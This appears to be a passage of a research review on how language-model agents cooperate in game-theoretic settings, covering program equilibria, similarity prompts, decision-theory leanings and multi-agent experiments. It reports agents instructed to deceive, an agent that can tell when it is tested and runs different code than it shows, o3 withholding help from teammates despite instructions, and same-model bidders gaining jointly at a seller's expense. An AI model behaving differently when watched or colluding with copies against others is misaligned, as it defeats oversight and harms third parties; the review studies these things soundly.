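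Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had instances of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, the agents saw each other's previous programs and wrote new ones that each made ten moves. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

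The researchers also simulated populations in which more successful types of agent became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game of collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

Reading code may not account for much of the cooperation. The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the record of past moves. Repetition alone can support cooperation in this game, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of transparency.

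Glass's tournament avoids this problem because its strategies cannot react to past moves. Each strategy is a short document in plain English. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally with the other or takes it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 decides which by applying the dictator's document to the recipient's. Nine strategies met one another and their own copies in both roles. Three of them show the pattern:

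| Strategy | Shared with | Received a share from |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror: share only with those who would share with it | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Generous: always share | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Selfish: always take | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Mirror came first and Selfish last. Generous did badly because some strategies took from any player that would share with a selfish player or that shared unconditionally.

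When Mirror meets its own copy, "both share" and "both take" are equally consistent with the document, just as with two FairBots. Claude chose sharing without relying on a theorem. This suggests that language models can reach by judgment an outcome that programs need Löb's theorem to reach, though a single model interpreted every document, and two agents that use different models might resolve the circularity differently. Sharing also required little sacrifice in this game. For a sum of 60, given how Glass valued money, the gain from receiving a share was about five times the loss from giving one, compared with twice in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here.

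### What readable code leaves unsettled

Transparency adds good equilibria without removing bad ones. If both people submit DefectBot, neither gains by switching, however well the programs can read each other. Duclaux and colleagues worked out all the equilibria for a set of eight programs that included DUPOC, CUPOD and DefectBot. The equilibria fell into three groups, one with full cooperation, one with mutual cooperation in 11 of 18 cases, and one with mutual defection. In simulations where successful programs spread, every population started at random ended in full cooperation. This result depends on which programs are available at the start. With two more programs in the set, the share of populations reaching full cooperation was 97.5 percent.

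The most capable agents are neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do. An agent can still simulate a network, but it needs a copy of the weights and the exact input that the network will receive.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, avoid proofs altogether. In their model each player sets a number, and the probability that a player cooperates rises with its own number and, γ times as strongly, with its opponent's. Both players adjust their numbers step by step to raise their own payoffs. From a neutral starting point, they move towards cooperation if γ exceeds

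γ\* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. With the payoffs used here, γ\* is 1/2. A player that becomes slightly more cooperative loses 1 for each unit of its own cooperation and gains 2γ from its opponent's response. But when small neural networks also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response at all, they did not reliably find their way to cooperation. The players can use transparency once it is built in, but selfish learning may not build it.

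Real agents will often know only part of each other's code, and a similarity score is one weak form of such knowledge. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of their eight programs an uncertain signal about which program it was facing. A program cooperated if it put enough probability on opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. With a threshold of 50 percent, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the signal removed 14 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent. With a threshold of 80 percent, the signal had to remove 48 percent, and a threshold of 100 percent required full transparency. These figures are for signals based on how the programs behave, and they would change with a different set of programs.

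Finally, the code an agent shows has to be the code it runs. Duclaux and colleagues studied games in which each player can always swap its program for one that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. They proved that the only outcomes single programs can then sustain in equilibrium are the equilibrium outcomes of the original game without code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. A player who publishes one program and secretly runs another can make such a swap. So can an agent that other players know only from tests, if it can tell when it is being tested.

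## How do language models play when told they face a copy?

A player can check an opponent's published code, but a language model usually has less evidence that it faces a copy. In most experiments, researchers add a sentence to the prompt saying that the other player is the same model or reasons in a similar way, and the model cannot verify this. These experiments therefore test how models respond to a claim of similarity, and in some of them the claim is false.

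### Without a hint, models defect

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which players gain by free-riding on others. Three have come up before: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, and the game in which three players can pay into a shared pot. In the fourth, one player decides whether to trust another with an investment, and the other can keep the returns. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

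Five of the six models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. The sixth, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20 percent of the time in the pot game. This looks more like confusion than generosity, because GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one move was better whatever the others did, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

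Kundu and colleagues found the same pattern in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with nine models, most of them newer. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all of them except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. So if these models cooperate when the prompt does mention it, the mention is probably the reason.

### What a similarity score changes

Kundu and colleagues then told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. They defined this in the prompt as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the model that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent had the same information. They tested eleven percentages, from 0 to 100, and collected ten decisions from each model at each one.

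Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at a score of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. All six reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps.

Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100 percent. GPT-4o both cooperated and defected at every score, and cooperated only a little more as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent, in seven of ten decisions, but went back to never cooperating as the score rose further. With ten decisions per score, a cooperation rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Small differences are therefore unreliable, but the gap between never and always cooperating is clear.

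The models' written reasoning explains some of this. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would reach the same conclusion, and most of those assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, cooperating gives more points on average when the probability is above 50 percent, as calculated earlier. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. Claude Haiku made this assumption in one of its decisions at 80 percent, and calculated an average of 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting.

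At 100 percent, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini argued that defection is better whatever the other player does, that an identical reasoner will see this too, and that both will therefore defect. Neither model made a mistake by the standards of causal decision theory (CDT), and Binmore makes much the same argument about rational players.

### Where the theory fits and where it doesn't

Changing the payoffs is a good test of whether models calculate. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 should make no difference, and it made no meaningful one. Making the other player's cooperation worth 5 or 10 points instead of 2 should lower the threshold from 50 percent to 20 or 10 percent. In those games, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10 to 30 percent.

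More reasoning also brought behaviour closer to the theory. Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, it switched sharply from defection to cooperation at about 50 percent, which matches the calculation.

Other changes had effects the calculation doesn't predict. "90 percent similar" and "10 percent different" should mean the same thing, but when the prompt described differences, Gemma cooperated only if the other agent was 0 percent different, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

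Models also did worse with two other players. In the pot game, contributing is the better choice if, on average, more than one of the two others also contributes, so the threshold is still a score of 50 percent. Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60 percent and above. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50 percent, there is only a 25 percent chance that both others will do the same. The models may have reasoned this way, but this overlooks the cases in which only one of the others does.

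In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like to go straight while the other swerves. Without a similarity score, most models swerved about 90 percent of the time. When told that the other driver was 0 percent similar, Gemma always went straight. The rationale is that a completely different driver won't make the same choice, so going straight is safe. That holds only if "0 percent similar" guarantees opposite moves, but it could just as well mean that the two choices are unrelated.

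### Scores without meaning

Kundu and colleagues also tested whether models check that a score is evidence about the other agent's move. They told five models where the score supposedly came from. The ten sources included a personality test, moral dilemmas, expert-level exam questions, Newcomb-like problems, and the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. In two of the sources, an external process assigned each agent a random sequence of die rolls or coin tosses, and the score compared the sequences.

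The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the source was, but it made little difference to how often they cooperated. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the die and coin scores were noise, and even they cooperated in roughly 25 and 67 percent of cases, respectively, when such a score reached 100 percent. Gemini and Claude Haiku treated the random scores much like the other scores. Naming a source also changed Claude Haiku's behaviour unexpectedly: its cooperation now kept rising with the score instead of collapsing near 100 percent.

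In another version, the prompt listed a similarity score as currently unavailable. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated anyway. These results suggest that the word "similar" itself affects the models' choices, apart from anything they infer from the number.

### Shared identity or expected agreement?

A model might cooperate with a copy because it favours its own kind, or because it expects the copy to do what it does. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated these explanations by analysing more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Some prompts told the model whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched, so their apparent loyalty to copies was an effect of expected agreement.

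This result fits evidential decision theory (EDT), but it doesn't rule out functional decision theory (FDT), since a model could reasonably assume that a stranger who always reaches the same conclusions it does uses a related decision procedure.

Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed some families of models in opposite directions. Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires, and this result would be expected if the models also interpret it differently. From a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 test scenarios, the researchers could partly predict its behaviour in new ones, explaining 51 percent of the variation on average and 70 percent at best.

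In *The AI in the Mirror*, a 2025 study by Long and Teplica that Kundu and colleagues cite, models repeatedly played a public goods game. They contributed different amounts when told that they faced their own named model instead of "another AI agent". Za and colleagues' result suggests that this happens because models take the shared name as a sign that the other player will choose as they do.

Agents can also estimate similarity from what they observe. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents built on foundation models plan their moves in simple social dilemmas and consistently reach stable cooperation where standard theory predicts mutual defection. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents see either a complete record of their earlier games with each other or a record of how each played against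 the same scripted characters.

The proposed explanation for the cooperation is an "embedded equilibrium", in which an agent that is unsure what it will decide treats its own deliberation as evidence about what a similar partner will do. When agents have played each other before, ordinary reciprocity could also explain their cooperation. The version with scripted characters is better evidence for the similarity explanation because the agents have no shared past to reward or punish.

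*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) covers 276 pairs of different models in eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated significantly more but produced less novel and creative work. The link remained after the researchers accounted for factors such as differences in performance. But the study compares existing models, which differ in many ways, so it cannot show that similarity caused the cooperation.

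### When copies have to match, and when they have to differ

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copies do well if both cooperate. Other games require them to agree on one of several equally good moves, or to make different moves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on all three kinds of problem in about 53,000 one-shot games. They told each model that the other players were running the same model, and allowed no communication. They also rotated the labels of the moves, so that a model could not appear to coordinate just by favouring the option listed first.

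Their two-player games have between 2 and 10 moves per player. If *a* is the total payoff that the copies achieve, the score is

(*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* ≥ *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if *a* < *N*,

where *O* is the best possible total, *W* is the worst, and *N* is the total in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. A score of 1 is therefore the best possible outcome, 0 is that equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible outcome.

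Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven game types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to make the same move but prefer different ones. The other 11 models were small, with downloadable weights, and their scores varied widely and did not improve with size. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and the public goods game, and most of the small models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

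A positive score often means less than the paper's title suggests, because a score of 0 is set at the worst symmetric equilibrium. Suppose two copies each get 1 for choosing the same one of two options. If both choose at random, they match half the time, which is an equilibrium and scores 0. If both always choose the same option, they score 1, but that is also an equilibrium. Similarly, copies that both hunt the stag in the stag hunt have only reached the better of two equilibria.

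Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma does depart from equilibrium play, but it may not be deliberate. With the payoffs used here, two copies that each cooperate with probability *p* score exactly *p*, so a model that chooses at random scores 0.5, close to what many of the small models scored. GPT-4o's behaviour shows that a weak model may cooperate simply because it hasn't settled on a move.

Sinishaw and colleagues also don't describe a comparison group of models that weren't told they faced a copy, so the experiment can't show how much of the coordination depended on that information.

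The small models did worst in games that reward different choices, where Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5. In a two-option game, a score that low means both players chose the same option more than 75 percent of the time. Tossing coins would have reduced this to 50 percent.

GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.86 in these games, so Sinishaw and colleagues' explanation, that the copies have the same information and no player number to break the tie, can't be complete. In a two-option game, copies with identical prompts and independent randomness would choose the same option at least half the time, so they could not score above 0. Something must have distinguished the copies. The researchers queried the two instances as Player 1 and Player 2, and a rule based on those numbers would be enough to break the tie, as it was for the numbered taxis. The smaller models may have had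 the same clue and failed to use it.

In the team games, two teams of two or three copies played each other, and the payoffs depended on how many members of each team chose each move. Only the 11 small models took part, because running the two larger ones would have cost too much. With two moves, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best, and every model scored above 0 when each team needed a certain number of members to choose a particular move. With three moves, nearly every model's score fell below 0 in nearly every type of game. Gemma 4 e4B's score for coordinating the two teams fell from 0.13 to −0.12.

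Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that extra moves make it harder to predict how teammates will split among them. A team of three can split 4 ways between two moves but 10 ways among three moves. In the two-player games, where each copy had only one other player to predict, extra moves did no clear harm. Each team game had only eight or nine runs, and the results may not generalize to larger models.

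### Matching without thinking about copies

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran the comparison that Sinishaw and colleagues lack. In this preregistered experiment, they asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching another participant's answer, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

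| Pairing | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| A model and its own copy | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| All pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies give the same answer more than half the time even when they have no reason to, which helps them in games that reward matching and hurts them in games that don't. They also respond to incentives, naming the number 1 in 5.8 percent of answers when any number would do and in 78.8 percent when they had to match.

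In these main tests, Ballestero and colleagues told the models only that the other participant was another language model. When they instead described it as an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points where matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 points where differing was rewarded. Both changes help, but they are tiny. Copies that already favour the same answers can match without knowing that they are copies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, two copies that reason the same way may both defect, and models cooperate only if they see the similarity as a reason to.

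The models could have differed much more often. When asked to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12 percent of the time. In their written reasoning, models that had to differ usually discussed choosing obscure answers, but two copies may think of the same obscure answer. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, helped them differ but made it harder to match.

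The researchers collected the main data in November 2025, so newer models may do better. They departed from their registered plan by accidentally including a sixteenth model and by replacing a statistical test that would have exaggerated significance. Leaving out any one model doesn't change the findings.

### Similarity compared with contracts and reputations

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, presents *CoopEval* and the study of similarity scores as parts of one research programme, which asks what arrangements help agents to cooperate. *CoopEval* tests four:

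- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round but can see a new partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, following a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
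- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their moves.

The models themselves propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them. Tewolde and colleagues proved that each arrangement can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although the proof for reputation depends on the version. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

Kundu and colleagues measured how similar five models were and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing their similarity scores. With the payoffs used here, a group's average payoff minus 1 equals its share of cooperative moves, so the results are easy to compare. The table leaves out similarity scores that the models estimated themselves.

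| Arrangement | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Share of possible gains in all four games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7% |
| Contracts | 84% | 80% |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 23% |
| Similarity on moral dilemmas | 73% | not tested |
| Similarity on a personality test | 71% | not tested |
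| Similarity on Newcomb-like problems | 43% | not tested |
| Similarity on expert exam questions | 2% | not tested |

Kundu and colleagues rank the scores from moral dilemmas and the personality test second, just above mediation. But they compare results from the Prisoner's Dilemma with averages over all four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, contracts, mediation and repetition all did better than these scores. The two studies also used different models, so small differences in the ranking mean little. When models estimated their own similarity from each other's answers or explanations, cooperation ranged from 40 to 80 percent.

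Contracts, mediators and repetition all did better than similarity scores. Unlike a score, they let a player's choice affect what it receives, so even an agent that follows CDT has a reason to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini ignored every similarity score, but GPT-5.2, a model from the same family, averaged 1.92 points with mediation and 1.83 with contracts, where full cooperation would give 2.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which models with higher payoffs became more common. With contracts, mediation or repetition, the populations ended with almost full cooperation. Without any of these arrangements, the more cooperative models died out.

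Reputation did little to encourage cooperation, and sometimes had the opposite effect to the one theory predicts. Players should cooperate more when they are likely to play again, since a bad record then hurts them more. But when models could see their partners' records in the Prisoner's Dilemma, average cooperation fell from 54 to 32 percent as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

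### Do models favour evidential decision theory?

Researchers have also asked models about decision theory directly. Oesterheld and co-authors built a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, some of which ask whether an agent should act on its similarity to another. According to Kundu and colleagues, this work was the first to show that more capable models tend to view EDT more favourably. Anthropic reported the same correlation in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 document describing the model's tests.

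This trend across models doesn't show that every capable model favours EDT, or that EDT is correct. More capable models may follow the arguments better, but they may also have absorbed more of the writing in which people defend EDT, or companies may have trained them differently.

Further training can change these leanings. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning (RL) in these games moved Kimi toward causal decision theory (CDT). This shift would make sense if training rewards each instance's move separately. Against any fixed mix of opponents, an instance that defects scores 1 point more than one that cooperates, so training would reinforce defection. The model would then have learned to treat the other player's move as fixed, as CDT recommends, even though its opponents were copies.

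### Reasoning or repetition?

Language models' training data probably includes a lot of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, superrationality and Newcomb's problem. A model that cooperates with a copy may have reasoned its way to that choice, or it may be repeating a familiar argument because the prompt resembles texts that contain it.

The best evidence that the models were reasoning is that several adjusted to new payoffs. A model that had only learned that similar agents cooperate would have no reason to switch at a lower score when cooperation became more valuable. When Gemini reasoned for longer, its switch also moved closer to the calculated threshold. As the score rose, the models' written reasoning mentioned superrationality more often, in up to 96 percent of cases. It seldom mentioned the players' total welfare. The models appear to have cooperated because they thought it would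 earn them more points.

Written reasoning is weaker evidence than behaviour, because a model can give a good argument without acting on it. When models in Ballestero and colleagues' study had to give different answers from their copies, the share of their reasoning that discussed obscure answers rose by 68 percentage points, but agreement between copies fell by only 31 points.

The prompt in Kundu and colleagues' experiment also supplied some of the reasoning. In the first version, the researchers told the model only that it was some percentage similar to its opponent, and models interpreted this in at least three ways. The researchers rewrote the prompt until most models took it to mean that the two agents reason and reach conclusions alike. The final prompt therefore comes close to stating the main premise of the argument for cooperating. Models that cooperated drew a conclusion from that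 premise, but they didn't have to notice for themselves that similarity mattered.

The models were much worse at judging whether the premise was true. Even DeepSeek and Gemma, which recognised random scores as noise, sometimes cooperated because of them.

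## How far do results from small games carry over to real systems?

In most experiments so far, a model chooses among a few moves, sees the payoff for every outcome, and knows something about the other player. Researchers use small games because they can work out exactly what theory predicts. But an agent that negotiates a contract or shares a codebase with other agents can do almost anything its tools allow, and nobody has written down what each outcome is worth. It may not know who else is involved or when the interaction will end, and its goals come from its training as well as its instructions.

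Any of these differences could make a small game a poor predictor of how real systems behave. Researchers have tested several of them by varying the games or by watching groups of agents at work.

### The same game in different numbers

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change how agents play, because it leaves every comparison between moves the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models, each playing a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. They stated the payoffs as penalties: 2 each if both players cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and, if only one defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the other player. They multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and ran 10,000 games, with prompts in five languages.

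The scale of the penalties substantially changed how often the models cooperated. Different models often moved in opposite directions, so the average was not representative of any of them. The size of the effect also depended on the language. Each agent was told that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead cooperated more if told they were cooperative.

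The languages are hard to compare because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. That flaw doesn't affect comparisons between scales within one language. Kundu and colleagues saw no such effect of scale in their one-shot games, so it may depend on the model, the game or the range of scales. Still, a cooperation rate measured in games played for points may not hold when the same model deals in cents or in thousands of dollars.

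### From one model to the next

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were fairly alike in competition and coordination, with coordination scores all between 0.62 and 0.85. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

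Cooperation also changed sharply between generations, and in opposite directions at two developers:

| Model line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models (Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

A company that tested GPT-4o Mini as a purchasing agent and then upgraded to GPT-5 Mini would have ended up with an agent that negotiated very differently. Model size also affects cooperation, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

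The extremes of the range are not strictly comparable. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played one another, their own copies, and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per condition. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. Its overall rate of 71.5 percent therefore depends heavily on which opponents it played, and doesn't predict how two instances of the model would treat each other. Affonso planned to vary the cover stories and stated goals but did not do so at scale.

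### Longer histories

If players know which round is the last, standard theory predicts that they will never cooperate. Nobody can punish a last-round defection, so both players defect in that round. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore brings no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But people typically still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

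Models differ widely in how much they cooperate in the last round of a game. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine and never in round ten. A test that stopped earlier, or didn't announce the last round, would not have shown this difference.

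Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a game where groups of four could pay into a shared pot for ten rounds. People contribute less as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, even when the prompt identified the last round. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that they recall a style of play suited to the type of game and do not reason from the current round. These are older models, and Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour suggests that the conclusion doesn't hold for all newer ones. Ten rounds is also very short compared with the work that agents now do.

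### Help that costs nothing

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player has a reason not to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether models follow instructions to cooperate when that reason is removed. Ten agents, all running the same model, worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could ask for a piece or send a copy of one at no cost. The prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

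A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of that and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent, while the more capable o3 reached only 17 percent.

To find out whether agents were unwilling to help or unable to do the work, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the work. When the system made every request and the agents only had to respond, o3 reached 15 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite, reaching 26 percent when the system answered requests and 86 percent when the system made them. Gemini was willing to help but poor at asking for what it needed or submitting finished tasks.

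The test doesn't separate the two causes perfectly, because the large number of automatic requests may itself have changed how agents behaved. Those requests should make the work easier, yet o3-mini's result fell from 50 to 17 percent. However, a small bonus for sharing greatly improved the results of models that had withheld information, which suggests they had been paying attention to their own revenue despite the instruction. An analyst who built a payoff table from the prompt would have given all ten agents the same goal and predicted full sharing. The eight models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

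### Estimating a game from simulations

Researchers don't have to guess which small game a complicated situation resembles. They can simulate the situation and estimate a payoff table from the results, a method known as empirical game-theoretic analysis. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, describe how it works:

1. Choose a few candidate strategies. Each can be a complete program.
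2. Simulate the full system many times for each combination of strategies, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Find the equilibria of the table.
4. Search outside the table for a strategy that would earn more against an equilibrium.
5. Add that strategy to the table and repeat, until the search finds nothing better.

In Wellman and colleagues' main example, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. The candidate strategies are to offer 30, 50 or 70 percent of what the good would add to the bidder's total value. Since the bidders are interchangeable, there are only ten combinations of strategies, and the researchers simulated each 10,000 times. The table shows one bidder's average payoff when the other two use the same strategy as each other.

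| Bidder offers | Others offer 30% | Others offer 50% | Others offer 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| 70% | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

The only equilibrium in the full table is for all three bidders to offer 30 percent. Each then earns 51.5, and a bidder who switches alone earns less. All three offering 50 percent just misses being an equilibrium, because a bidder who switches to 30 percent earns 36.9 instead of 36.8. Sampling error could account for a difference that small.

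The next step is to look for a more profitable strategy. Wellman and colleagues simulated a bidder who offers 40 percent while the others offer 30. It earned 50.5, which was not enough to make switching worthwhile, so the equilibrium held. They also estimated this payoff without new simulations by averaging the entries for 30 and 50 percent, which gave 47.9. An error of that size could make a profitable strategy look unprofitable.

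These results don't rule out that a bidder could gain by offering 20 percent or by planning ahead for the later auctions. The equilibrium also means only that no bidder gains by changing strategy alone. If one developer supplies all three bidders and updates them together, the relevant comparison is between their earnings when all three use the same strategy. Each earns 51.5, 36.8 or 22.0, depending on which strategy they share, so the copies gain by bidding low together, at the seller's expense.

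Adding strategies to a payoff table doesn't always make the analysis more accurate. Suppose a game has four strategies. The first three always earn 1, 2 and 3, whatever the opponent does. The fourth earns 4, 6 and 8 against the first three, and 4 against itself. An analyst who starts with only strategy 1 and adds the others in order first finds that both players use strategy 1, although either could gain 3 by switching to strategy 4. This overlooked gain rises to 4 with two strategies in the table and 5 with three, and falls to zero only when the analyst adds the fourth. Searching for the best reply to strategy 1 would have found strategy 4 immediately. PSRO, a population method used to train game-playing agents, automates this search with reinforcement learning.

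Too few simulations can also produce false equilibria. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games and found many false equilibria after 100 runs per combination of strategies, but fewer as they increased the runs to 1,000. If every payoff in the estimated table is within ε of the true one, a player in an equilibrium of the table can gain at most 2ε in true payoff by switching to another strategy in the table. This guarantee doesn't cover strategies outside the table or mistakes in the simulator. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects the equilibria of the table to those of the full game, so confidence in the results rests mainly on experiments.

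The method can still answer practical questions. Trading agents in a simulated supply-chain tournament were buying far too many parts, and researchers used the method to test whether higher storage costs would stop them. The agents bought less as costs rose, but no reasonable cost was high enough to stop the overbuying. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies the same kind of averaging to games in which players act repeatedly in a changing environment.

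Computing time is the main limit on how large a game the method can handle. One run of the supply-chain game took seven hours of processor time. With ten interchangeable agents and ten strategies, there would be 92,378 combinations to simulate, and each would need many runs.

### Predicting large boards from small ones

Extrapolation from small games has worked well in at least one case. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones rated the networks by playing them against one another, and compared the best with a program that plays perfectly at these sizes.

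On every board, once a network had started to improve, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was perfect. A network with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes 7⁶, or about 118,000, times as much. Curves fitted only to the smaller boards accurately predicted results on the larger ones, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones included more board sizes in the fit.

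*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) later found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago, and showed that strength also grows predictably with network size. Developers can use these patterns to choose the best network size for a given budget before training.

Hex was a favourable case because the rules and the goal stay the same as the board grows, Jones could test every size in between, and both players want only to win. No comparable series of steps leads from a two-by-two Prisoner's Dilemma to a market full of agents. Elo ratings also rest on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. They can predict average strength without revealing a weakness like the one attackers found in KataGo.

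### Groups of agents built on one model

Observing agents in richer environments tests more directly whether results from small games carry over. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents, in which the copies often made the same choice even when many others were possible. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name.

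The agents' similarity didn't reliably help them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, they adopted the same strategy and all defected at once, which sharply reduced their payoffs. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Both outcomes resemble what small games predict for selfish copies. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

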